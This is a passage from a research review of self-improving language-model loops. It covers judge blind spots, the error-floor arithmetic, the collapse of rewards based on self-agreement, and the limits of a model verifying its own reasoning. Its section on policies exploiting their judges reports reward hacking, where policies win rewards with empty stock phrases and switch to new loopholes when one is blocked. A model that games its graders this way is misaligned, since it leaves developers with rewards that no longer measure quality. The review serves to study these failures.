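The denominator is the judge's overall acceptance rate, so a kind of answer becomes more common whenever the judge accepts it more often than average. Of 100 answers in the first round, the judge accepts 63 right ones, 4 detectable errors and 9.5 blind-spot errors, so 82.4 percent of the 76.5 accepted answers are right. All columns in the table except $J$ are percentages.

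| After round | Right | Detectable errors | Blind-spot errors | Accepted by the judge | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 76.5 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 82.4 | 5.2 | 12.4 | 87.0 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 1.2 | 13.6 | 89.8 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 85.4 | 0.3 | 14.3 | 90.5 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 84.2 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 90.8 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 80.3 | 0.0 | 19.7 | 91.0 | −0.05 |
| 20 | 70.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 91.5 | −0.05 |

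Accuracy rises at first because the judge removes the detectable errors. Blind-spot errors also increase from the first round, but the gain in accuracy hides them. Once the detectable errors are gone, only right answers and blind-spot errors remain, and the judge slightly prefers the errors. Accuracy peaks after round 3 and is back near its starting level by round 20.

An engineer without labels would see only the acceptance rate, which rises throughout. Testing the judge on labeled answers before training would not have given a warning either, because $J$ starts at a respectable 0.45, when most wrong answers are detectable. After three rounds $J$ is negative, although the judge has not changed, because the policy has stopped making the errors that the judge was good at detecting.

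Accuracy declines only if the judge accepts blind-spot errors more often than right answers. After $n$ rounds, the ratio of right answers to blind-spot errors is

$$7 \times \left(\frac{0.90}{0.95}\right)^{n}$$

If the judge accepted 85 percent of the blind-spot errors instead of 95, the fraction would be greater than 1. The loop would then correct these errors, and accuracy would reach 92.5 percent after ten rounds. With equal acceptance rates, accuracy would settle at 87.5 percent. The judge could also prevent the decline by accepting 96 percent of right answers, even if it still accepted 95 percent of the blind-spot errors.

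The example simplifies by pooling all problems. Many loops instead select among answers to the same problem, and this selection changes nothing if the policy always answers that problem the same way. The example also assumes that training on one kind of answer doesn't affect the others, but a policy that gets better at algebra may make fewer errors of every kind.

### Policies that exploit their judges

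The clearest cases of exploitation involve answers with no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, only had to compare the policy's answer with a reference answer. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Most were stock phrases for introducing a solution, with no solution after them, and the judge consistently accepted them.

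Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on ten empty answers, some of them only a punctuation mark or a blank space. On questions from many subjects, the judge from the failed run accepted them 51 percent of the time on average. Llama 3 70B accepted them 66 percent of the time, GPT-4o 10 percent, and OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 less than 1 percent. A Qwen model with only 7 billion parameters accepted them 9 percent of the time, so a larger judge isn't necessarily safer. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote, did not reliably help and sometimes made the problem worse.

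This weakness is easy to repair. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The two resulting judges accepted almost none of the ten empty answers, although none of the ten appeared in the added examples. The smaller judge also agreed with human graders about as well as the best existing judges. The repair works because developers can produce empty answers in bulk and know that they are wrong, which they can't do for convincing mistakes they haven't noticed.

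A judge may have many weaknesses, and a policy won't necessarily find the worst one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which one it would exploit first. They listed 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answer and measured, before training, how often the policy wrote each kind and how often the judge accepted it. The product of these two rates, which they call exposure, determines how many undeserved rewards the policy collects per step at the start of training.

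Lyu and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the policy. On its own, it wrote answers that could exploit the judge in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and three control runs of 300 steps showed no exploitation. They therefore taught the policy to write such answers occasionally, then ran 33 experiments with seven judges. The policy exploited its judge in 12 of them. In all 12, it first exploited the kind of answer with the highest exposure, but in only six was this also the kind the judge accepted most often.

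All 12 cases occurred on hard problems, where the more vulnerable judges accepted about 20 percent of the policy's early answers, compared with more than 60 percent on easy problems. As in the ten-round example, a kind of answer spreads if the judge accepts it more often than average, so an empty answer could spread on hard problems with a much lower acceptance rate. In a few runs, a kind of answer that the judge accepted more often later replaced the one the policy had exploited first. This also follows from the example, because initial frequency matters less with each round and the acceptance rate matters more.

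The experiments also show why a judge's test accuracy is a poor guide to its safety in training. One judge assessed 97.9 percent of ordinary answers correctly, yet the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was made from was less accurate, at 93.3 percent, but the policy exploited that model in only one run. Blocking a single weakness gave little protection. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the kind of answer the policy had used to exploit the judge. The policy switched to another kind, and the exploitation began only 10 to 20 steps later than it had without the rule.

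The policy in these experiments was small, and the researchers had planted the bad habits, so the results don't measure how often exploitation happens in ordinary training. Newer judges also vary widely in how often they accept meaningless answers. Qwen3.6-35B accepted one such answer on 84.7 percent of problems, while the related Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 kinds on at most 1.5 percent.

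Exploitation can also be subtler. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports on software agents that improve by revising their own setup and keeping the revisions that a judge scores highly. One valid revision had no real content but matched the judge's phrasing, and the score went up. In the same study, a judge tuned to agree with human labels on 80 percent of a small subset agreed with them on only 51.9 percent of the full test suite. The policy that collapsed under RRM-32B while its reward kept rising may be another subtle case, although nobody has identified what it exploited.

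### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Some loops use no separate judge. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each problem. They treated the most common final answer as correct, without using known answers, and gave each solution a reward of 1 if it ended in that answer and 0 otherwise.

If 14 of the 32 solutions reach the right answer and 10 share a wrong one, the reward favors the right answer. If 9 are right and 15 share a wrong answer, the reward favors the wrong answer just as strongly. This training helps at first because the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt is.

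Shafayat and colleagues trained a policy on each of three collections of mathematics problems and tested it on three separate competition sets. The policy's peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training, whichever collection it trained on. With two of the collections, its peak accuracy matched the best results of reinforcement learning with known answers.

The third collection, DAPO, has 17,398 problems and is harder. Accuracy rose as quickly as it did in training with known answers for the first 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with known answers continued to improve the policy. The reward for agreement jumped just as accuracy fell. After the collapse, the policy wrote essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Training on one of the easier collections for more than two passes led to a similar collapse.

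A policy that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself, so it earns the maximum reward. In the ten-round example's terms, the acceptance rate for this error is 100 percent, higher than for any real attempt at a hard problem. Rewarding agreement is more fragile than using a fixed judge because the policy's own behavior sets the acceptance rates, so the reward for an error rises as the error becomes more common.

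Shafayat and colleagues show that stopping training early preserves the gain. The reward uses no labels, but the developer still needs a small set of problems with known answers to choose when to stop.

Self-rewarding language models, introduced in 2024, use one model as both policy and judge. The model writes several answers to a request, grades them, and trains on its own preferences. Meta-rewarding models, from the same year, also grade their own verdicts, so that the judge improves along with the policy. This extra step can catch mistakes that the model recognizes on a second look, but not those it makes again when grading the verdict.

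Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improvement, including the work that followed these models. They conclude that self-training works where answers are checkable, as in code and mathematics, and gets worse where they are not, and that the strongest demonstrated improvements come from loops with the most reliable checks. Self-rewarding loops, they write, "hack their own judges". These broad conclusions don't show how often such loops fail, and the literature is young, with 74 percent of the papers dating from 2026. But even in mathematics, Shafayat and colleagues found that the policy collapsed when the problems had checkable answers, because nothing in the loop checked them.

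### Errors that never reach the training data

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studies a loop that trains only on corrections, not on the answers its judge accepts. A small, cheap model answers each question and a stronger one judges the answer. If the judge rejects it, a strong model writes a replacement, which goes to the user and into the small model's training data. The researchers kept the known answers for measurement and never showed them to the judge.

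Let $q$ be the share of the policy's answers that are wrong and $\beta$ the share of those wrong answers that the judge accepts. Users then receive

$$\varepsilon = q\beta + (\text{errors in the replacement answers})$$

Training can directly reduce only the errors the judge rejects, because accepted errors produce no corrections. Rajput and colleagues conjecture that the accepted errors therefore remain, so the error rate can't fall below about $q_0\beta_0$, their rate before training. With the starting numbers from the ten-round example, this floor would be 0.30 × 0.45, or 13.5 percent. Blind-spot errors don't multiply here as they do in that example, because the policy isn't copying them.

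Rajput and colleagues could not test the floor on real models because training made the small models worse with every source of corrections they tried. In one run, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Across rounds, the true error rate of the delivered answers ranged from 14 to 32 percent, while the judge's estimate stayed near 3 percent. The gap is too large to be an accident of one run, though another run might follow a different path.

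They could measure the blind spot itself, which doesn't depend on training. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, $\beta$ rose from 0.12 for a policy of 0.5 billion parameters to 0.55 for one of 14 billion, with little difference among the largest policies. Better policies made fewer errors, but the remaining ones were harder to detect. If the same happens as a policy improves through training, the judge's acceptance rates won't stay fixed as they do in the ten-round example, and it will accept a larger share of the remaining errors each round.

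A stronger judge helps considerably. On hard competition problems, $\beta$ fell from 0.42 with GPT-4o-mini to about 0.05 with GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 rejected 46 percent of all answers, although only 39 percent were wrong, which implies that it accepted about 85 percent of the right ones. On average, this judge is far from the condition for decline. But there may still be a small group of errors that it nearly always accepts. We can't detect such a group from $\beta$, which counts an accepted error the same way whether the judge would accept it every time or accepted it only once by chance.

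To test the floor, Rajput and colleagues used a simulation in which training does improve the policy. The task was to sort inputs into ten classes, and the judge accepted every answer in one region of the input space. They compared five loops over eight rounds and averaged the results over 20 runs.

| Loop | Final error rate of delivered answers (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 33.4 |
| Trains on corrections and on accepted answers | 29.6 |
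| Trains on corrections only | 24.9 |
| Perfect judge, trains on corrections only | 0.0 |
| Perfect judge, trains on all answers | 0.0 |

An error floor did appear, but it was lower than the conjectured 33.4 percent because what the policy learned elsewhere partly carried over to the region where the judge accepted everything. Training on both accepted answers and corrections improved accuracy, though less than training on corrections alone. Accuracy did not decline as it did in the ten-round example, probably because the simulated judge accepted right and wrong answers equally often in its blind region, so selection did not favor errors.

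Rajput and colleagues acknowledge that a floor follows almost arithmetically from the simulation's design, which keeps blind-region errors out of the corrections. The simulation supports the reasoning behind the conjecture but can't show how high the floor is for language models.

### Loops with the right answers

Perfect verdicts don't guarantee lasting improvement either. In *Superficial Self-Improved Reasoners Benefit from Model Merging*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put two small Qwen models and Llama 2 7B through three rounds of self-training on problems from GSM8K and MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. Instead of a judge, they used STaR, which keeps only solutions with the right final answer.

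Accuracy rose on problems like those in the training data and mostly fell on two other sets of mathematics problems. With standard methods, even the gains on familiar problems began to reverse in the first or second round. Mahan and colleagues' judges showed a similar pattern, getting worse on unfamiliar comparisons even though labels were used to filter their training data in every round.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the loss to memorization. They found that self-training changed the middle layers most, while the early and late layers matter most for mathematical reasoning. Averaging the trained model's weights with the original model's after each round largely prevented the loss.

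But self-generated text may not be the cause. Yuan and colleagues saw the same concentration of changes in the middle layers when they trained on a small amount of real data. When they trained one of the Qwen models on a stronger model's solutions, its accuracy rose from 24.3 to 45.0 percent on MATH but fell from 90.0 to 72.8 percent on one of the unfamiliar sets. Narrow training data may be enough to explain both results. The ten-round example does not capture this problem because it counts only right and wrong answers, not how the policy reaches them or whether its method works elsewhere.

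### Loops that improved the model

In the most successful example, the loop trains the judge instead of the policy. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) used three stages to build a judge that compares two answers, with a separate model writing the judge's training rationales.

1. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to justify a given preference, using 40,500 pairs of answers with human-written feedback.
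2. This writer produced rationales for one million pairs that had labels but no explanations, and the judge trained on them.
3. In each of three rounds, the judge labeled up to 500,000 new, unlabeled pairs, the writer justified the labels, and the judge trained again on the new and old data combined.

In the earlier stages, the writer produced several rationales for each pair, and a scoring rule favored those that were likely for that pair but unlikely as general text, which removed boilerplate that would fit any comparison. In the self-training rounds, the judge labeled each pair several times and took a majority vote, and the researchers dropped low-confidence labels. Finally, they trained the judge again on the pairs with human-written feedback.

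The judge, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 85.7 percent on RM-Bench and 81.0 percent on JudgeBench, compared with 79.2 and 76.9 percent for an ordinary generative judge trained on the same labeled pairs. The gains were largest in reasoning and mathematics. On JudgeBench, accuracy rose from 69.4 to 83.7 percent on reasoning questions but hardly changed on knowledge questions. The judge also did well when choosing among as many as 30 candidates, while some score-only reward models got worse as the number of candidates grew.

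The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loop, because the new judge also had rationales from a larger model and a final round of training on human feedback. When Wang, Mu and colleagues varied the amount of data, most of the improvement came from the first 1.5 million examples, of which a million had labels. The later rounds without labels added less. The tests also measured only verdicts, so we can't tell from them whether the rationales became sounder.

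Several design choices probably kept the loop stable. The labeled pairs stayed in the training data, every round used new material, and the writer didn't change. The loop also stopped after three rounds, which is when accuracy peaks in the ten-round example. Voting and confidence thresholds remove uncertain labels, but not errors that the judge makes confidently every time, so the loop might not have stayed stable over more rounds.

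Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, looked for a better signal within the policy. They kept the reward for agreement that Shafayat and colleagues used and added a small bonus for some of the solutions that agreed with the majority. The bonus favors solutions in which the policy's uncertainty about each next word varies a lot over the whole text but changes smoothly from one part to the next, a pattern that earlier research had linked to successful reasoning. The bonus is too small to make a solution that disagrees with the majority score higher than one that agrees.

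They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 30 competition problems without known answers and tested it on those problems and three other benchmarks. Average accuracy was 25.9 percent before training, 25.5 percent with the agreement reward alone, and 27.6 percent with the bonus. On the three other benchmarks, accuracy was 1.2 points higher with the bonus than without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.3 to 2.9. For a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was the same with and without the bonus.

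The evidence is stronger for a version that used known answers. Gwak and Ritter collected solutions to older competition problems and kept only those with the right final answer. Average accuracy was 27.6 percent when training weighted these solutions equally and 29.5 percent when it gave more weight to those with the favored pattern. The confidence interval for this gain runs from 0.4 to 3.4 points. The experiment covered a single round of training, so it doesn't show what would happen in a longer loop.

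The bonus did not favor better reasoning, as judged by another language model. For Qwen3-1.7B, solutions that scored highest on the uncertainty pattern lost to randomly chosen correct solutions 7.7 percentage points more often than they won. Solutions in which the policy was most confident won more often than random ones, yet giving them more weight produced a smaller gain in training. These results show that a policy's accuracy can rise without any sign that the loop is selecting sounder reasoning. They don't prove that worse reasoning makes better training data, because Gwak and Ritter used different solutions for the two tests.

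## Why a model cannot certify its own reasoning

In some of the loops in the previous section, internal signals improved while accuracy fell. The acceptance rate rose in the ten-round example, as did the reward for agreement in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment. A better internal signal might catch some of these failures, but no internal signal can reveal an error that the model repeats every time it checks its reasoning.

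### Two worlds that look the same from inside

Suppose every document in a model's training data gives 1893 as the year a certain bridge opened. In world A, the documents are right. In world B, they all repeat the same misprint, and the bridge opened in 1898. The training text is identical in both worlds, so training produces the same model. When a candidate answer gives the year as 1893, the model, acting as judge, accepts it every time, even in world B, where the answer is wrong.

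An engineer who can consult only the model has several ways to try to find out which world this is.

- Ask the judge to check again. It works from the same weights and the same text, so any given rationale is exactly as likely in world A as in world B.
- Read the judge's confidence. The probability of "Yes" depends only on the weights and the text, so it is the same in both worlds.
- Sample many rationales and see whether they agree. They come from the same distribution in both worlds, so the expected level of agreement is the same.
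- Have a copy of the model review the rationale or, as in meta-rewarding models, grade the verdict. The copy learned the same date.

Let $D$ stand for everything the model produces during these checks, and let $T$ be any test that reads $D$ and either certifies the answer or doesn't. Then

$$P_A(D) = P_B(D) \quad\Rightarrow\quad P_A(T \text{ certifies}) = P_B(T \text{ certifies})$$

The answer is right in world A and wrong in world B. A test that certifies it 95 percent of the time in world A also certifies it 95 percent of the time in world B. A test can avoid ever certifying the error only if it never certifies the answer, even in world A.

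The checks don't provide weaker, probabilistic evidence either. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P_A(D)}{P_B(D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

An engineer who thought world A nine times as likely as world B before a thousand rechecks should think the same afterwards.

Further training doesn't change this. The loop computes each new policy from the previous model's outputs, which have the same distribution in both worlds. The policy after one round therefore has the same distribution in both, and so does the policy after any number of rounds.

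### What the argument assumes

One premise of the argument is that no information about the answer enters from outside. Much of what researchers call self-improvement doesn't meet this condition. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines it as repeated improvement without continuous human supervision, and allows teacher models and automated evaluators. A loop that runs code or consults an answer key fits that definition, but the argument doesn't cover it, because the output of the code or the contents of the key can differ between the two worlds. In the bridge example, one dated photograph of the opening ceremony might be enough to tell the two worlds apart.

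The other premise is that the error is consistent. Suppose instead that a judge accepts the \$42 answer to the cable problem in 20 of 32 rationales and rejects it in 12. At least 12 of those verdicts must be wrong, whatever the right answer is. The judge can discover this without help, although the count doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. Similarly, if it accepts both \$42 and \$34 as answers to the same problem, it can tell that at least one verdict is wrong, but not which.

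The argument changes slightly for mathematics, because the answer to a word problem follows from its text and not from a fact about the world, such as the year a bridge opened. No possible world makes \$42 the right answer to the cable problem, so we compare two problems instead of two worlds. If we delete "each", so that Hulu and Disney Plus cost \$10 together, \$42 becomes the right answer. A judge that always overlooks "each" treats the two problems alike, so its rationales, confidence and votes don't show which one it was given.

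This version is easier to escape because the overlooked word is in the text. A different kind of check, such as listing the price of every service separately, might reveal it. So for reasoning, we have to find out by experiment whether a model's checks share its original mistake.

The argument applies to people as well as language models. A mathematician who rereads a proof with the same misconception they had when writing it cannot certify it either, yet people find many of their mistakes by rereading. The argument's practical importance depends on how many errors a model makes that none of its own checks can catch.

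### The generation-verification gap

One way to approach this question is to measure how much a model's answers improve when it selects among them itself. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, call this improvement the generation-verification gap. Let $f$ be the policy, $g$ the judge, $\hat{u}_g(x,y)$ the judge's score for candidate $y$ on problem $x$, and $w$ a rule that turns scores into weights. Selection changes the policy's distribution of answers to

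$$f[w(\hat{u}_g)](y \mid x) \;\propto\; f(y \mid x)\; w(\hat{u}_g(x,y))$$

and the gap is

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

where $J$ is the average quality of the answers, measured against the truth. If the rule gives accepted answers a weight of 1 and rejected ones a weight of 0, the gap is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. For self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

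In an example from Song and colleagues, Weng earns \$12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes. Three of five candidates reach the right answer of \$10. Another treats 50 minutes as half an hour and gets \$6, and the last makes the same mistake and adds an imaginary \$2 bonus. The judge accepts two of the right candidates and the one with the bonus. Accuracy rises from 60 percent among all five candidates to 66.7 percent among the accepted three, a gap of 6.7 percentage points. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each problem by the largest improvement possible. Here that is 6.7 divided by 40, or about 17 percent.

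With the notation of the previous section, where $p$ is the share of right answers and the judge accepts right and wrong ones at rates $a_R$ and $a_W$, the gap is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(a_R - a_W)}{p\,a_R + (1-p)\,a_W}$$

The gap is positive whenever the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. A judge can therefore have a large gap and still accept one kind of wrong answer almost every time. At the start of the ten-round example, the gap is 12.4 points even though a third of the errors are already in the blind spot. A model also can't measure its own gap, because $p$, $a_R$ and $a_W$ in the formula all depend on which answers are right.

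Song and colleagues used known answers to measure the gap in several families of open models that had not yet had instruction training. They sampled 128 answers per problem from each model, and the model judged each answer once. On grade-school and competition mathematics, most medium and large models had a positive gap when they wrote out their reasoning before scoring an answer. The smallest models had almost none, even though they solved some of the problems. With the more stable scoring methods, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute.

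Two other tasks gave less expected results. On trivia questions, Qwen-2 models answered between 6.5 and 41.5 percent correctly, depending on size, but selection improved accuracy by less than one point at every size. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either knows such a fact or doesn't, so checking its answer adds little. On 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, where a solution is much easier to check than to find, only the largest models benefited, which suggests that an answer that is easy to check in principle may still be too hard for a particular model to check. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8 percent of the puzzles, and selection raised this by 17 points.

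Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, qualify the result for trivia. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognize a right answer before they could produce it, but this gap usually closed with more training. So whether a model has a gap on a fact depends partly on how often it has been trained on that fact.

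Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on a changed version of each fact. The models gave the new answer, but they still often confirmed the old one when asked about it. The model's answers alone are enough to reveal this conflict, since a fact of this kind has only one current answer. But further questioning would not reveal which answer is current unless the model had also learned something about the order of events.

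The gap also shrinks as a loop continues. In the ten-round example, it falls from 12.4 points in the first round to 2.8 in the second and 0.2 in the third, then becomes negative. Song and colleagues found a similar decline in real models. When they repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on grade-school problem solutions that the models themselves had accepted, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate across model sizes. Some of the first-round accuracy gain came from the models learning the required answer format.

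They also tracked the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts was right. It rose over the rounds for small $k$ but fell for large $k$. The models became more reliable on problems they could already solve fairly often, but lost some right answers they had found only occasionally. A gap of zero means that selection no longer helps, which happens both when a model has settled on wrong answers and when it has no wrong answers left.

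One of their results suggests that a model can judge an answer in more than one distinct way. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored the same answers by three methods, the correlations between the scores were only 0.18 to 0.39. Keeping only the answers that passed several methods usually improved selection, so many of the errors that passed one check must have failed another, even though the same model ran both.

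### Improvement without new information

A positive gap is compatible with the two-worlds argument if the improvement comes from information already in the model rather than from outside. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) attribute the improvement to such information, which ordinary generation doesn't fully use. They call the process of extracting it sharpening.

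Generation can miss a model's most likely solution. Suppose a model starts its solution with word A 60 percent of the time and word B 40 percent of the time. After A, three continuations are equally likely, so each complete solution has a probability of 20 percent. After B, the model continues the same way 90 percent of the time, so that solution has a probability of 36 percent. A program that picks the most likely word at each step starts with A and misses the most likely solution. Finding that solution can be extremely hard when solutions are long, but computing the probability of a given solution is easy.

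Huang, Block and colleagues define a sharpened model as one that approximately returns the answer with the highest self-reward,

$$\hat{\pi}(x) \approx \arg\max_{y}\; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x; \pi_{\text{base}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original model. The self-reward can be any score derived from that model alone, including its own verdicts. For most of their theory they use the simplest choice, the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole answer. They tested this score on seven models and six tasks by sampling 50 answers and keeping the most probable one. This often gave better results than picking the likeliest word at each step. On competition problems, one small model's right solutions were noticeably more probable than its wrong ones.

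Training on selected answers also provably produces a sharpened model if the original model gives enough probability to high-scoring answers. A version based on reinforcement learning can work when that probability is lower, if it deliberately explores unusual answers. These theorems concern the model's reward for its own answers, and don't show that the answers it favors are correct. That is an assumption, which holds for some tasks and models and fails for others.

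The formula for reinforcement learning makes this easy to see. With the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, weighted by $\beta$, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

where the last step uses the logarithm of the probability as the self-reward. Suppose that a model has only two possible answers and gives them 60 and 40 percent. With $\beta = 1$, training squares the probabilities and rescales them, which gives 69 and 31 percent. With $\beta = 0.25$, the result is 88 and 12 percent. If the favored answer is right, accuracy rises from 60 to 88 percent. If it is wrong, accuracy falls from 40 to 12 percent, and the calculation is the same in both cases.

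### Asking a model to look again

Sharpening can work only if a model learns something about its first answer by reviewing it. Early experiments were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer, and answer again. After two reviews, GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 95.5 to 89.0 percent. GPT-3.5's fell from 75.9 to 74.7 percent on the same problems, and from 75.8 to 41.8 percent on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. On the grade-school problems, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

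Earlier studies had reported large improvements from self-correction. Huang, Chen and colleagues found that some of these studies had used an answer key to stop the process as soon as the model had the right answer. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7 percent this way on multiple-choice questions with five options. Guessing at random among the remaining options after each wrong answer would have reached about 88 percent, so nearly all of the improvement could have come from the answer key. In another earlier study, the review prompt described the task more fully than the original prompt. When Huang, Chen and colleagues put the full description in the original prompt, a single attempt scored 81.8 percent and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1 percent.

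Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, reported similar difficulties in reasoning and planning. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues instead that self-correction works if the model always picks its most likely output and the review prompt doesn't suggest that the answer is wrong. That study covers four models and gives no error bars. Huang, Chen and colleagues had already tested two models under much the same conditions. GPT-4-Turbo dropped from 91.5 to 90.0 percent on 200 problems, a difference of only three problems, but Llama 2 dropped from 62.0 to 36.5 percent. These settings may prevent some of the harm, but they weren't enough for Llama 2.

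These models are now old, and the broad claim that language models can't correct their reasoning no longer holds. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that models often recover when researchers insert an error into their chain of thought. Some models point out the mistake, while others continue with the right value. Even models without special training in reasoning can do this. But an inserted error is probably easier for a model to notice than one of its own, because the model might never have made it.

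### Models that grade their own work

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test for natural errors in difficult reasoning. It contains 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of which require a proof instead of a short answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps. The three models then marked the same steps, including their own.

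Gemini and GPT-5 both detected the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions. Gemini's low detection rate on its own work may therefore reflect errors that are hard to find, rather than a blind spot for its own mistakes. Claude's errors were the easiest for all three models to detect, while Claude accepted most steps no matter which model had written them. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of grading one's own work, because some models' errors may be harder to detect than others'.

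Pandit and colleagues also asked whether checking is easier than solving. For each problem, they compared the share of steps a model got right with the share it later judged correctly. The second share was usually higher. This is encouraging, but a judge needs little skill to achieve it. A judge that accepted every step would match the first share, and it would exceed that share if it rejected more wrong steps than right ones. The weaker judges in the study accepted nearly every step.

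Longer reasoning improved the judges, but repeated sampling barely helped. With a small open model from OpenAI set to reason briefly, a majority vote over up to 16 attempts did no better than a single attempt. One would expect this if the model repeated most of its errors across attempts, since voting removes only errors that vary between them.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, isolated the effect of grading one's own work. They used six small models that can read images, and questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model answered the questions and then judged wrong answers from all six models, in a fresh conversation and without knowing who had written them. In simplified form, their statistical model is

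$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1 - P(\text{accept})} = \alpha_{\text{judge}} + \gamma_{\text{writer}} + \delta_{\text{judge}}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{judge} = \text{writer}]$$

Here $\alpha$ accounts for how readily a judge accepts answers from any writer, $\gamma$ accounts for how convincing a writer's errors are to any judge, and $\delta$ measures the remaining effect of the judge and writer being the same model.

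In all six cases, a model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher when the error was its own, by a factor of 2.3 to 8.5. If a judge accepts 60 percent of comparable errors by other models (odds of 1.5 to 1), it would accept 78 percent of its own errors at the low end of this range and 93 percent at the high end.

Jin and colleagues tested whether a model favors its own answer because it has just read it. They hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again. In 79.0 percent of cases, it produced the same error or one compatible with it, so most of the agreement doesn't depend on seeing the answer. The two-worlds argument depends on this consistency in the model's errors.

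Jin and colleagues then let each model revise its answers over five turns, using its own verdicts as feedback. Depending on the dataset, between 67 and 96 percent of the answers that started out wrong ended wrong but accepted by the model, and at most 6 percent ended right. Average accuracy fell from 41.2 to 38.6 percent.

The paper's method, MirageCheck, reduced the problem without outside help. It has the same model answer the question afresh, then turns any disagreement with the original answer into a narrow question about the image. If one answer places a shadow in the left lung and the other in the right, for example, the narrow question is only where the shadow is. The model answers it without seeing either earlier answer, then decides which one the observation supports. With this check in the five-turn loop, the share of initially wrong answers that the judge accepted at some point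 fell from 87.7 to 42.7 percent. Accuracy no longer declined, but at 41.3 percent it was almost exactly the same as at the start.

MirageCheck works because some errors are consistent only under one kind of questioning. It can't help when the model gives the same wrong answer twice, because there is no disagreement to investigate. All six models were small, and five accepted wrong answers far more often on medical images than on general ones, so these percentages don't apply to large models or to mathematics. But the study shows that a model's own errors can be especially hard for it to detect, and that better questions expose some of them.

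### Steps that aren't there

Some flaws are hard to detect no matter who made them. Pandit and colleagues give an example in which Gemini proved a general claim for only one value, and another model accepted the step without mentioning the gap. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied such omissions systematically. They took sound explanations of moral judgments about pictured situations and, in each, removed a necessary step, added a contradiction, or added an invented detail. Six models and 800 people then looked for errors.

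| Flaw | People who reported an error (%) | Detection by the six models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 39.4 | 30–68 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 70–94 |
| Invented detail | 66.3 | 50–88 |

People also reported errors in 15.5 percent of the sound explanations, so their real success rate with missing steps was lower than the rate in the table. Park and colleagues explain that a contradiction or invention is visible on the page, but to find an omission, readers have to work out what should have been there. Some readers may also have considered the missing step too obvious to mention.

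Repeating the check helped little. Park and colleagues ran it five times on 50 explanations with a missing step, and a single check found 28.4 percent of the omissions on average. If every omission had been equally easy to find and the checks independent, five checks together would have found 81 percent. They found only 42 percent, because they repeatedly missed the same omissions, so five checks found few that one or two would have missed.

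Changing the prompt helped much more. A general request to look for errors found 31 percent of the omissions, while a prompt that listed the possible types of flaw found 79 percent. Both raised false alarms on 20 percent of the sound explanations. A prompt aimed at omissions found 90 percent but raised false alarms on half of the sound explanations. Whether a judge consistently overlooks a flaw may therefore depend as much on the prompt as on the model. But the engineer has to know which kind of flaw to ask about, and Park and colleagues knew to ask about omissions because they had planted them.

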